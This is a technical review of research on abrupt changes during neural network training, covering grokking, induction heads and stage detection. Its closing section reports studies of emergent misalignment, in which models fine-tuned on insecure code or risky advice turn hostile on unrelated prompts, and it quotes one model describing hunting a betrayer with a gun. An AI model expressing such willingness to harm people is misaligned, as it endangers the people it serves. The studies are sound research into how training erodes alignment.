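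Chen and colleagues tested this on a small network that compresses six features into two hidden neurons and then reconstructs them. If we plot each feature's two weights as a point, the solutions form regular polygons. The pentagon leaves one feature out and has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7. The hexagon includes all six and has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. Its λ is higher because it constrains three more weights and biases, each of which adds 0.5 to λ. When they sampled from the Bayesian probabilities, they found the main switch between polygons that the theory predicted.

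They then trained the same kind of network in the ordinary way. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. They propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", that a Bayesian switch underlies each sudden change in training. Solutions appear in the same order in training as in the Bayesian switches, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since saddle points can also make training move in steps from simple solutions to complex ones.

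The two kinds of switch should be kept apart because they come from different processes. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given a certain amount of data. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, often with a fixed dataset, and can spend a long time near a solution that has very little Bayesian probability. In the two-weight network, shrinking the starting value from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 doubled the wait from 4.6 to 9.2, although the data and the possible solutions stayed the same. The free-energy formula can't account for that difference because it doesn't include starting weights or training time.

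Grokking raises a further problem, because the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calculates λ for small networks with squared activations and reports that estimates of it during training track the start of generalisation and correlate with how severe the grokking is. This suggests that λ is a useful progress measure, but it doesn't explain the delay. If two solutions have exactly the same training loss, the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy at every sample size above one, so a Bayesian learner would have no reason to memorise first and generalise later on the same data. The order must come from the path of training, as in the account of Varma and colleagues, where the network learns the generalising circuit more slowly. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory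 to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) leaves open how far free energy can predict when a model will grok.

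## After a jump, has the network learned a rule or better shortcuts?

A theory of why the loss falls suddenly doesn't explain what the network has learned. It may have learned a rule that works in every case, or a set of shortcuts that happens to work on the test examples. People often call these shortcuts "pattern-matching", but the term covers three different faults, and each has to be tested for separately.

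### Three meanings of pattern-matching

Testing a network on unseen examples can show whether it is only recalling its training examples, but how much else the test shows depends on what is new about them. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements form 14,400 ordered pairs, and the networks trained on 40% of them. The other 8,640 pairs were new combinations of familiar rearrangements. A high score on these pairs rules out recall, but doesn't show what the network would do with a rearrangement it had never seen.

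A network may also use a surface feature that correlates with the right answer. Suppose it must pick the larger of two numbers, and in its training data the larger number always has more digits. It can succeed by counting digits, even on unseen examples from the same source. Testing it on a shifted distribution, with pairs such as 89 and 23, exposes the shortcut because counting digits can't separate numbers of the same length.

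The hardest case to detect is a real procedure that works only on data like the training data. Imagine an adder that carries a one when two digits add up to ten or more, but can't pass on a carry it has received. It answers 47 + 38 correctly. In 47 + 58, the tens digits add up to nine and the carry from the units brings them to ten, but the adder fails to carry the one into the hundreds. It still gets about 96% of two-digit additions right, so a tester who doesn't suspect the fault could easily mistake the errors for noise. A more direct test is to intervene on the circuit, switching on the units' carry inside the network and checking whether the hundreds digit ever changes.

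### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also score 100% on the same task using different procedures. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "clock" for the trigonometric circuit that Nanda and colleagues had found in modular addition, and describes a second algorithm, the "pizza".

The clock and pizza algorithms both start by placing each number on a circle. The clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying cosines and sines. The pizza averages the two positions, which gives a point inside the circle. This midpoint lies at half the combined angle or opposite it, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network then finds the line nearest the midpoint, much like finding which slice of a pizza a point is on. That step needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

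The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores, where w is the angle for one unit:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor narrows the gap between the pizza algorithm's scores for right and wrong answers when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2. At the lowest frequency, the clock algorithm gives 2 a score of 1.00 and the best wrong answers 0.62 for either pair. The pizza algorithm gives 0.90 and 0.56 for 5 + 4, but only 0.22 and 0.14 for 6 + 3. On a twelve-hour dial it can fail completely, because the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, although their sums are 8 and 10.

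Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that added modulo 59. They differed in attention: one network learned how much weight to give each input, while the other gave every input equal weight. Three results pointed to the pizza in the equal-weight network:

- A small change to either input's position affected the scores in almost the same way (a similarity of 99%), as it should if the network only adds positions. In the network with learned attention the similarity was 33%.
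- The score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs.
- When Zhong and colleagues deleted all but one circle from the number codes, accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero at particular differences. With three circles it was 91%. The other network reached 100% with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

The deletion is the most persuasive of these results because the pizza formula predicts which pairs should fail. It also shows how the network can work despite a flawed procedure. Numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another, so a network that uses several pizzas can still get right the pairs that one of them would miss.

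Zhong and colleagues then varied attention from equal to fully learned. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect test accuracy met a strict criterion for circular number codes, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the algorithms of the networks that fitted neither description for later study.

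### Are they really two algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one strategy. They model this strategy on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. For example, if a sum modulo 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5, it must be 7.

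A prime such as 59 can't be split like this, but a network can do something similar. Each neuron is active for a band of neighbouring numbers on its own circle, and that band contains the right answer. Different frequencies put the numbers in different orders, so the bands overlap mainly at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound that implies only four random frequencies are enough at modulus 59, and eight at modulus 5,900, to give the right answer at least an even chance of leading all others by more than a tenth of its own score.

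This account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues', since programmers can also write one search algorithm in several ways. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the signals entering the hidden neurons of a single frequency. A clock should produce a ring there, because it has already added the angles. The supposed clock network instead produced a filled disc, as the pizza network did, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. The neurons in both networks were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered distinctive of a pizza.

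The disc is strong evidence that the "clock" network had not finished adding the angles before its hidden layer. But although the two kinds of network share a representation at one layer, they still respond differently to changes in their inputs and to the loss of circles. Whether that means they use different algorithms depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. Everyone in this dispute agrees that the networks compute the sum for every pair.

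### How networks combine rearrangements

In a similar dispute, two groups studied the same kind of network on the same task of combining rearrangements and reached different conclusions.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each rearrangement can be assigned one so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. The network would look up a matrix for each input, multiply them, and score each candidate answer by undoing it and checking how nearly the result leaves everything in place. Adding angles on a clock is a special case of this method.

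Two patterns that this theory predicts explained 85% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only those patterns cut the test loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues also found the matrix entries in the network's input and output weights and reported that they could extract the product from the hidden neurons.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the set-up but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. It concluded that the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

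In a simplified version of one such neuron, places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If the first rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 2, it contributes 2, the value of place 2. If the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5, it contributes −2, the negative of that value. Together they move the object from place 1 to place 5, and the total is zero, so the neuron outputs zero. If the object that ends up in place 5 started anywhere else, the total is not zero. The ReLU blocks negative totals, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those. With a pair like this for each of the 25 combinations of starting and final place, the network can identify the whole rearrangement.

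Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this task. Removing the neurons that didn't follow a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 networks. They also changed the networks in ways that should have predictable effects. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which keeps the size of negative totals, lowered the loss.

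In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and the results went in the same direction. A successful intervention is therefore not decisive, because it may fit several explanations equally well, though a failed one can still refute an explanation.

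Wu and colleagues found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons without fully explaining how the neurons work together. Their account starts from a small set of vectors that each matrix only rearranges. For the most common matrices in these networks, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron built from such a set shows both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern.

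They tested each explanation with a compact proof, a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy without trying every input. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee is weak. This is how the methods compared on 100 networks:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
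| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The middle average combines guarantees close to 100% for about half the networks with guarantees of zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a zero guarantee turned out to deviate from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in turning that account into a proof. But the proofs strongly support the vector-set account in about half the networks. They also show that passing both earlier tests was not enough, since all 100 networks had the matrix and coset patterns.

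### Two-step questions after grokking

In modular addition, researchers can test every possible input. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task that allows tests beyond the training distribution. They trained transformers on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. If Ana's teacher is Bruno and Bruno's home town is Lima, the network should answer "Lima" when asked for the home town of Ana's teacher, without writing out the intermediate step.

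In experiments by Wang and colleagues, networks began to answer unseen two-step questions correctly long after fitting their training data. They succeeded only when the facts involved had already appeared in other two-step training questions. They failed when the facts had not appeared in any two-step training question, even though they had learned each fact individually.

This happens because the circuit's lower layers look up the first fact and pass the result ("Bruno") to the upper layers, which look up the second. The upper layers need their own copy of the second fact, but training does not push them to store a fact that never appears as a second step. The network has learned a procedure with a limited range, and a test on ordinary unseen questions would not have revealed the limit.

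On a comparison task, such as deciding which of two people is older, the networks also succeeded outside the training distribution. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time, so the network doesn't need a second copy of any fact. Both tasks produced grokking, but the resulting circuits differ in how far they generalise.

### Arithmetic from many partial heuristics

Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text seem to combine simple shortcuts. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined models including Llama 3 and Pythia, and traced their answers to a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. When a model adds 26 and 31, one neuron might make answers between 50 and 60 more likely, and another might do the same for answers ending in 7. Together they favour 57, the only number that fits both patterns.

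Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of such heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy. Each heuristic applies to many sums, so this is not recall, but it isn't the column-by-column method that children learn either. These models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any working, so the result may not describe how current models calculate.

A rule and a collection of heuristics are less different than they seem. A pizza algorithm with one circle is also a partial heuristic, because it fails on inputs that are far apart. The full network is reliable because its circles together cover every pair of inputs. Nobody can check every possible sum in a language model, so its collection of heuristics may have gaps.

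### What the timing of a jump can tell us

The speed of an improvement doesn't show which kind of solution the network has found. Bertolotti and Cazzola define a generalising solution as one whose loss over all inputs is about as low as the true function's. The clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a sufficiently complete set of heuristics could all meet this definition, so they could produce the same final score.

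A late jump can lead to a procedure with a limited range, as it did in Wang and colleagues' networks. Networks can also learn a general procedure without a late jump. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks with plenty of training data learned the trigonometric circuit without any delay. The heuristics in language models don't depend on a late jump either, since Nikankin and colleagues found that they were already the main source of arithmetic accuracy early in training.

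Jeong and colleagues removed the delay without adding data. To combine rearrangements of five objects, a network needs 16 of the 120 dimensions available for its number codes, and they calculated in advance which 16. When they confined the codes to those dimensions from the start, the median time to reach 95% test accuracy fell from 64,050 steps to 150. They also calculated that a network that can tell only whether each input is odd or even can't be right more than one time in 60, however long it trains, because 60 equally likely answers remain. In networks without the restriction, the codes moved towards the necessary dimensions long before test accuracy rose.

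This is good evidence about what information these networks need and why they take so long to generalise. It doesn't distinguish between the matrix and coset accounts, because the same dimensions can support both patterns.

How well researchers can tell a rule from shortcuts depends on the task. If the task is a finite table, they can check every answer, then use interventions and compact proofs to narrow down how the network gets its answers. On an open-ended task, they can rule out a particular shortcut by testing cases where it would give the wrong answer, but they can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

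## Do language models reorganise suddenly during pretraining?

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one small task, often from examples repeated thousands of times. In pretraining, a language model learns many skills at once from text that is mostly used only once. A sudden change therefore has to affect a large share of the tokens to show in the average loss, and at least one change does show there.

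### Induction heads

An attention head gives each earlier token a share of its attention. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. Suppose a text contains the name "Orsolya Venn" and later repeats "Orsolya". If each word is one token, the head attends mostly to "Venn", which followed "Orsolya" the first time, and makes "Venn" more likely to come next.

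This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so the position of "Venn" also records that "Orsolya" came before. At the second "Orsolya", the induction head finds the earlier position with a matching record and copies "Venn" as the predicted next token. This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the heads are applying a general rule rather than looking up common phrases.

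In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) connected induction heads to in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and tracked it throughout the training of 34 transformers.

In models with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in this window. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, a gap of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

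Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump where the loss briefly fell faster instead of levelling off. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had no bump and showed little in-context learning.

Predictions for individual tokens changed as they would if the models had started copying from earlier text. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in language would not explain that decline.

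### How sudden the change was

In large models, the change came only 1–2% of the way through training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but it lasted as long as all the training before it. In the small models, which trained on about 10 billion tokens, it ran from about 1 to 3 billion, twice as long as the training before it. The steepest part may have been shorter, but the whole change was brief only compared with a full pretraining run.

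Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, and all models with the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. The close agreement in timing is therefore weaker evidence than 34 independent runs would give, although small models trained on a different dataset showed the same change. The learning rate was also rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which falls within the window when the small models changed. The rising learning rate can't be the whole cause, because one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no bump.

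A possible reason for the abruptness is that each half of the induction circuit is of little use without the other, as with the two weights in the deep linear network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer's loss with two numbers, δ and β. The first layer's attention to the previous token depends on δ:

share of attention from the i-th token = e^δ / (i + e^δ − 1)

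For the tenth token, this share is 10% when δ is 0, 23% when δ is 1 and 69% when δ is 3. The other number, β, sets how strongly the second layer favours positions whose first-layer information matches the current token. The calculated loss is almost flat when δ and β are near zero, drops sharply when both are around 1, and then flattens again. The two flat regions correspond to two plateaus in the training curve. The calculation assumes that the remaining weights adjust very quickly. It gives the values of δ and β at which the loss drops, but not how many training steps the drop takes.

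### Interventions on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by making induction heads easier to form. Each token has a key, a set of numbers that attention heads use to find it. The modified models could mix each token's key with the previous token's:

new key = m × own key + (1 − m) × previous token's key

The model learns a value of m between 0 and 1 during training. An attention head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than they did without it.

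They also removed heads one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the change to the end of training. In small models that also had MLP layers, removing these heads reduced in-context learning, but it is harder to tell whether the heads produced most of it. In-context learning could also come from interactions between the attention and MLP layers, and removing a head would disrupt those too.

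For six larger models, with 13 million to 13 billion weights, the evidence is only correlational. Olsson and colleagues had no full set of ablations for them and only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, compared with 200 for each small one. Each checkpoint came at twice the step number of the previous one. In most of these models, the checkpoints around the window were at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside it. Induction heads and in-context learning could therefore have appeared at quite different times within that period and still seemed simultaneous.

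A shared cause is also possible, because the models may have learned at this point to combine the outputs of different layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. Some induction heads in the largest model also matched words across translations or recognised simple categories, so they may do more than copy. But these are a few selected examples, and they don't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

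### Stages that the loss curve hides

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for changes without deciding in advance which structure to follow. They tracked λ, singular learning theory's measure of complexity. To estimate λ at a checkpoint, they made many small random changes to the weights and recorded how much the loss rose on average. They then smoothed the curve of λ over training and marked a stage boundary wherever it briefly levelled off.

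This study divided the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights into five stages. The last column of the table below compares the length of each stage with the length of all the training before it.

| Stage | Steps | Main change | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone | – |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and begins to use word position | 6.2 |
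| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning appears | 1.0 |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found | – |

Only the third stage was clearly short compared with the training before it. Hoogland and colleagues identified the boundaries on a logarithmic time axis, which may partly explain why later stages tend to last longer. They found similar divisions with other seeds. The stages are good evidence that the model learned different things at different times, but a boundary between stages is not the same as a sudden reorganisation.

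The induction circuit also began to form before any related change could be measured in the model's outputs or attention patterns. In stage 2, the heads that would later make up the circuit started to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal activity. In-context learning therefore appeared after gradual preparation, much as the rise in test accuracy did in the modular-addition networks.

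A second model gives a clearer example of changes that the loss can miss. It had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The ordinary test loss could not detect this decline because it is measured on typical inputs. During the same period, λ fell substantially and many weights in the final layers went to zero.

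This fall in λ is hard to explain with the theory of saddle points, in which deep linear networks learn increasingly complex solutions. λ also fell in stage 3 of the language model's training, and Hoogland and colleagues could not fully explain either case. With their method, researchers can detect a change they weren't looking for, but they still need other measurements to find out what changed. Hoogland and colleagues had also not yet established that changes in λ cause the changes in structure.

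### Attention to grammar

The strongest causal test comes from masked language models, which learn to fill in words hidden in a text. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Angelica Chen (not the Chen who studied the polygon solutions), Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a BERT model with three seeds. They followed attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations. In "the tired gardener watered roses", one head might connect "tired" to "gardener" and another "roses" to "watered".

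They measured this structure by using the heads' attention to predict which word each word depends on, then counting how many predictions were right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence of each pair is acceptable. A model choosing at random scores 50%.

In all three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000, a period about half as long as the training before it. The grammatical attention structure appeared almost entirely in a spike at the start of this drop, then levelled off. BLiMP scores rose afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

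Chen and colleagues placed each change at the point where a curve accelerated most. This rule, like the similar one for POLCA's breakthroughs, can't show that a change is sudden. The plots are better evidence, and so is the fact that the breaks remained when they used continuous scores and when they plotted the curves against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

They then tested whether grammatical ability depends on the attention structure by adding a term to the loss during training:

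new loss = original loss + strength × attention to grammatical neighbours

A positive strength penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. These were the averages after 100,000 steps:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

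When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the attention score nor the BLiMP score showed a clear jump. The model lost 7 of the 24 points it otherwise scored above the 50% guessing level on BLiMP, or about 30% of its grammatical ability. So the structure is necessary for part of that ability, but the model can learn much of it by other means. Some of the loss may simply occur because the penalty blocks a direct route for information between related words.

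This test shows more than removing a head from a finished model, which can't show whether the model needed that head to learn. It also counts against treating the attention score as a direct measure of ability, because rewarding the structure made the model worse overall without improving its grammar, and the score did not correlate with capabilities across random seeds.

Briefly suppressing the grammatical structure seemed to help, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. With suppression, a different strategy appeared at around step 6,000. If Chen and colleagues stopped suppressing the structure before then, the model could still develop it. If they stopped much later, the sharp rise never came. Stopping while the other strategy was forming produced the worst models. The strategy a network develops early can therefore affect what it learns later.

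### An abrupt change in vocabulary

A sharp change in the text a model generates is weaker evidence of reorganisation than a change in its attention, because the text may change for several reasons. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a character-level transformer with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, using five seeds. They generated text at successive checkpoints and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

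At first the model produced mostly fragments. The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Hong and Hong also reported abrupt changes in two measures of how evenly words were spread through the text. They place the reorganisation between steps 230 and 250 and describe it as a phase transition that the loss curve doesn't show.

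Their main measure, the index of dispersion, doesn't support this conclusion. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each window, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. They interpreted a value near 1 as randomness and a lower value as hidden order. During training, the index for correct words fell from near 1 to a lower value, while the index for incorrect words rose to near 1.

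But the two counts always add up to 21, so they have the same variance. If that variance is 2 and a window has on average 3 correct and 18 incorrect words, the values are 0.67 for correct words and 0.11 for incorrect ones. If the averages are reversed, so are the values. The values therefore must swap order once correct words become the majority, however gradually that happens. The other measure, the distance from a Poisson distribution, has a similar problem. A Poisson distribution has no upper limit, so a count approaching its maximum of 21 will deviate from that distribution.

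The method used to generate the text may also have sharpened the change. By default, it always chose the most probable next character. If the probability of a "u" after "yo" rises smoothly from 49% to 51% and overtakes that of a space, the output switches at once from "yo" to "you". A control could apply the same measures to artificial text in which the share of correct words rises steadily.

Hong and Hong don't state how often they saved checkpoints, so it is hard to judge their claim of a 20-step transition. Some of their results suggest a longer one, since the growth in correct vocabulary accelerated from step 250 to step 400. Averaging over five seeds also obscures how fast each run changed. The model clearly began to write real words fairly early in training, but Hong and Hong measured only its output, and they acknowledge that how this relates to its internals is still an open question.

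### Grokking in a larger model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They tested ten equally spaced checkpoints on mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Before each test, they gave the checkpoint a little extra training in following instructions.

They did not find grokking across the model as a whole. Different groups of training text reached a stable, low loss at different times, and test scores improved later. The delay was longer for mathematics and coding. They then paired groups of training text with similar groups of test questions and reported "local grokking" in each pair, meaning that the answers improved after the training loss had settled.

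They grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered correctly, which makes a jump almost inevitable. The model must have answered every question in a group wrongly at the checkpoint just before, so the group's accuracy goes from 0% to 100% between two neighbouring checkpoints. Guessing alone can produce this pattern. If a model guessed on 10,000 questions with four options each, about 120 would be wrong at the seventh of ten checkpoints and right at the last three. A better test would group the questions using one set of answers and measure the jump on another.

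"Memorised" also has a different meaning here. Li and colleagues apply it to text on which the model's loss is low and stable, but OLMoE was trained on most of its text about once. They point out that the loss on a text may settle before the model has trained on it. The model would then be predicting that text from what it had learned elsewhere, which is already a form of generalisation.

The internal measurements are more relevant to reorganisation. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. An input's pathway is the sequence of experts it uses across the layers. Li and colleagues compared pathways by edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. For example, the pathways 3–17–5–22 and 3–17–9–22 differ by one change. They report that the pathways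 of different training examples became more similar after the loss on those examples had settled, and that the experts selected for each example became more consistent from layer to layer.

This is evidence that the organisation of an open model can keep changing while its loss on the same text stays flat. It doesn't show that the change is abrupt, because neighbouring checkpoints are about a tenth of the training run apart. Both pathway measures correlated strongly with test scores, but almost any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate. Pathways are also a coarse record, because an expert could start to compute something different without changing any pathway. Following individual features within the experts would be more informative.

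### What is unknown for frontier models

Developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints of their most capable models, so outside researchers can't check whether those models change in the same way. A finished model may contain induction heads, but researchers can't tell from it when they formed or how long they took to form. A published loss curve would show only changes large enough to remain visible after averaging over many kinds of text, although methods that split the loss might reveal smaller ones.

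A handful of released checkpoints would not be enough either. If induction heads form within the first 2% of training, checkpoints at 10%, 20% and so on would all come after the change. A later change that lasted 1.5% of the run would have only about a 15% chance of including a checkpoint. Repeating a frontier model's pretraining with several seeds would also be very expensive, so even developers with every checkpoint may not know which changes would recur.

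## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause sudden reorganisation?

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model, but many can train a finished one further and save checkpoints every few steps. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a smaller set of examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a reward determines which of them become more likely. Researchers have reported abrupt changes in both. They have mostly measured what the models write, which shows how fast behaviour changes but leaves largely open whether the networks also reorganise suddenly inside.

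### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave answers to unrelated questions that expressed a willingness to harm people. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly more widely.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example from two fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Both completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

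The claim that something switches inside the model comes from later work by Edward Turner and co-authors. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner's group produced the effect with a very small change to a model and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, which they linked to a phase transition in the weights they were training.

### Looking for the internal switch

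Rao and colleagues tested this claim on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights. They froze those weights and trained only adapters, which are small additions to a layer:

new weights = frozen weights + scale × B × A

B is a tall, thin table of numbers, A is a short, wide one, and the rank is the number of columns in B. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full update would change a million numbers, whereas a rank-1 adapter has 2,000 and a rank-32 adapter has 64,000. Some runs used a single rank-1 adapter, and others used rank-32 adapters in many parts of the model.

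The training data were 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a sound one. Some models trained on risky answers, then sound ones, then risky ones again. Others started and ended with sound answers.

To detect sudden turns, Rao and colleagues drew two arrows from the adapter's position at each step. One pointed to its position five steps earlier and the other to its position five steps later. The cosine of the angle between the arrows is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it doubles back. For example, a path from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 0) gives −1, and one from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1) gives 0.

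The measure spiked near step 200 in the first round of risky data, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds it rose and fell in waves, whether the model was getting better or worse. This comparison is flawed because the spike comes from a rank-1 run and the misalignment scores cited alongside it come from rank-32 runs, but Rao and colleagues report that the waves appeared in both set-ups.

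A second apparent switch was in the model's behaviour. After training on only 40 examples of sound advice, the share of misaligned answers fell steeply, and a second round of risky advice did not bring them back. To measure this, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each every 25 steps, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Cutoffs like these can make a gradual change look sharper.

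Much of this apparently instant and lasting recovery came from a superficial difference between the two datasets. Rao and colleagues noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

These results weaken the case for an internal phase transition, but they come from one model and mostly one dataset, with a further check on medical advice. Rao and colleagues also tracked the adapters' weights, not the model's internal activity, and what a network computes can change rapidly even when its weights follow a straight path. If both weights in the two-weight network start equal, for example, they move along a straight line, so the rotation measure would stay at −1 while the loss fell sharply.

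### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein studied timing in many more models. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained matching versions on secure code. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as showing emergent misalignment only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. This control matters because any fine-tuning can erode a model's safety training.

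Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect with both random seeds, while three other models showed it with one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last checkpoint without a significant gap in each of these seven runs fell between steps 8 and 36 of about 40. By then the models had learned 75% to 100% of the insecure-coding task, or 93% on average.

Misalignment mostly became detectable after the task was nearly mastered, but it may have been growing before that. In the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the final gap was 2.29 points (p = 0.010). If the scores were equally noisy earlier in training, a gap had to reach about 1.7 points, or three quarters of its final size, to be significant. A gap that grew steadily from the first step would not reach 1.7 points until around step 30. The search for the onset also ran backwards from the end of training and stopped at the first checkpoint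 without a significant gap, so a single checkpoint that fell short of significance by chance could make the onset look later than it was.

The evidence of a delay is clearer in the main DeepSeek-V3.1 model. In one run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. But the checkpoints were four or five steps apart, so only about two fall within that plateau. That is too few to show that the later change was short compared with the training before it.

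The order also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average before they were 40% of the way through learning the task. They suggest this is because bad medical advice is closer in meaning than code is to the test's questions about harm. Even with code, two runs lost accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, before they had learned more than 6% of the task. The low rate of 2 in 12 therefore applies to insecure code, so it doesn't conflict with the misalignment that Rao and colleagues produced in a 14-billion-weight model with financial advice.

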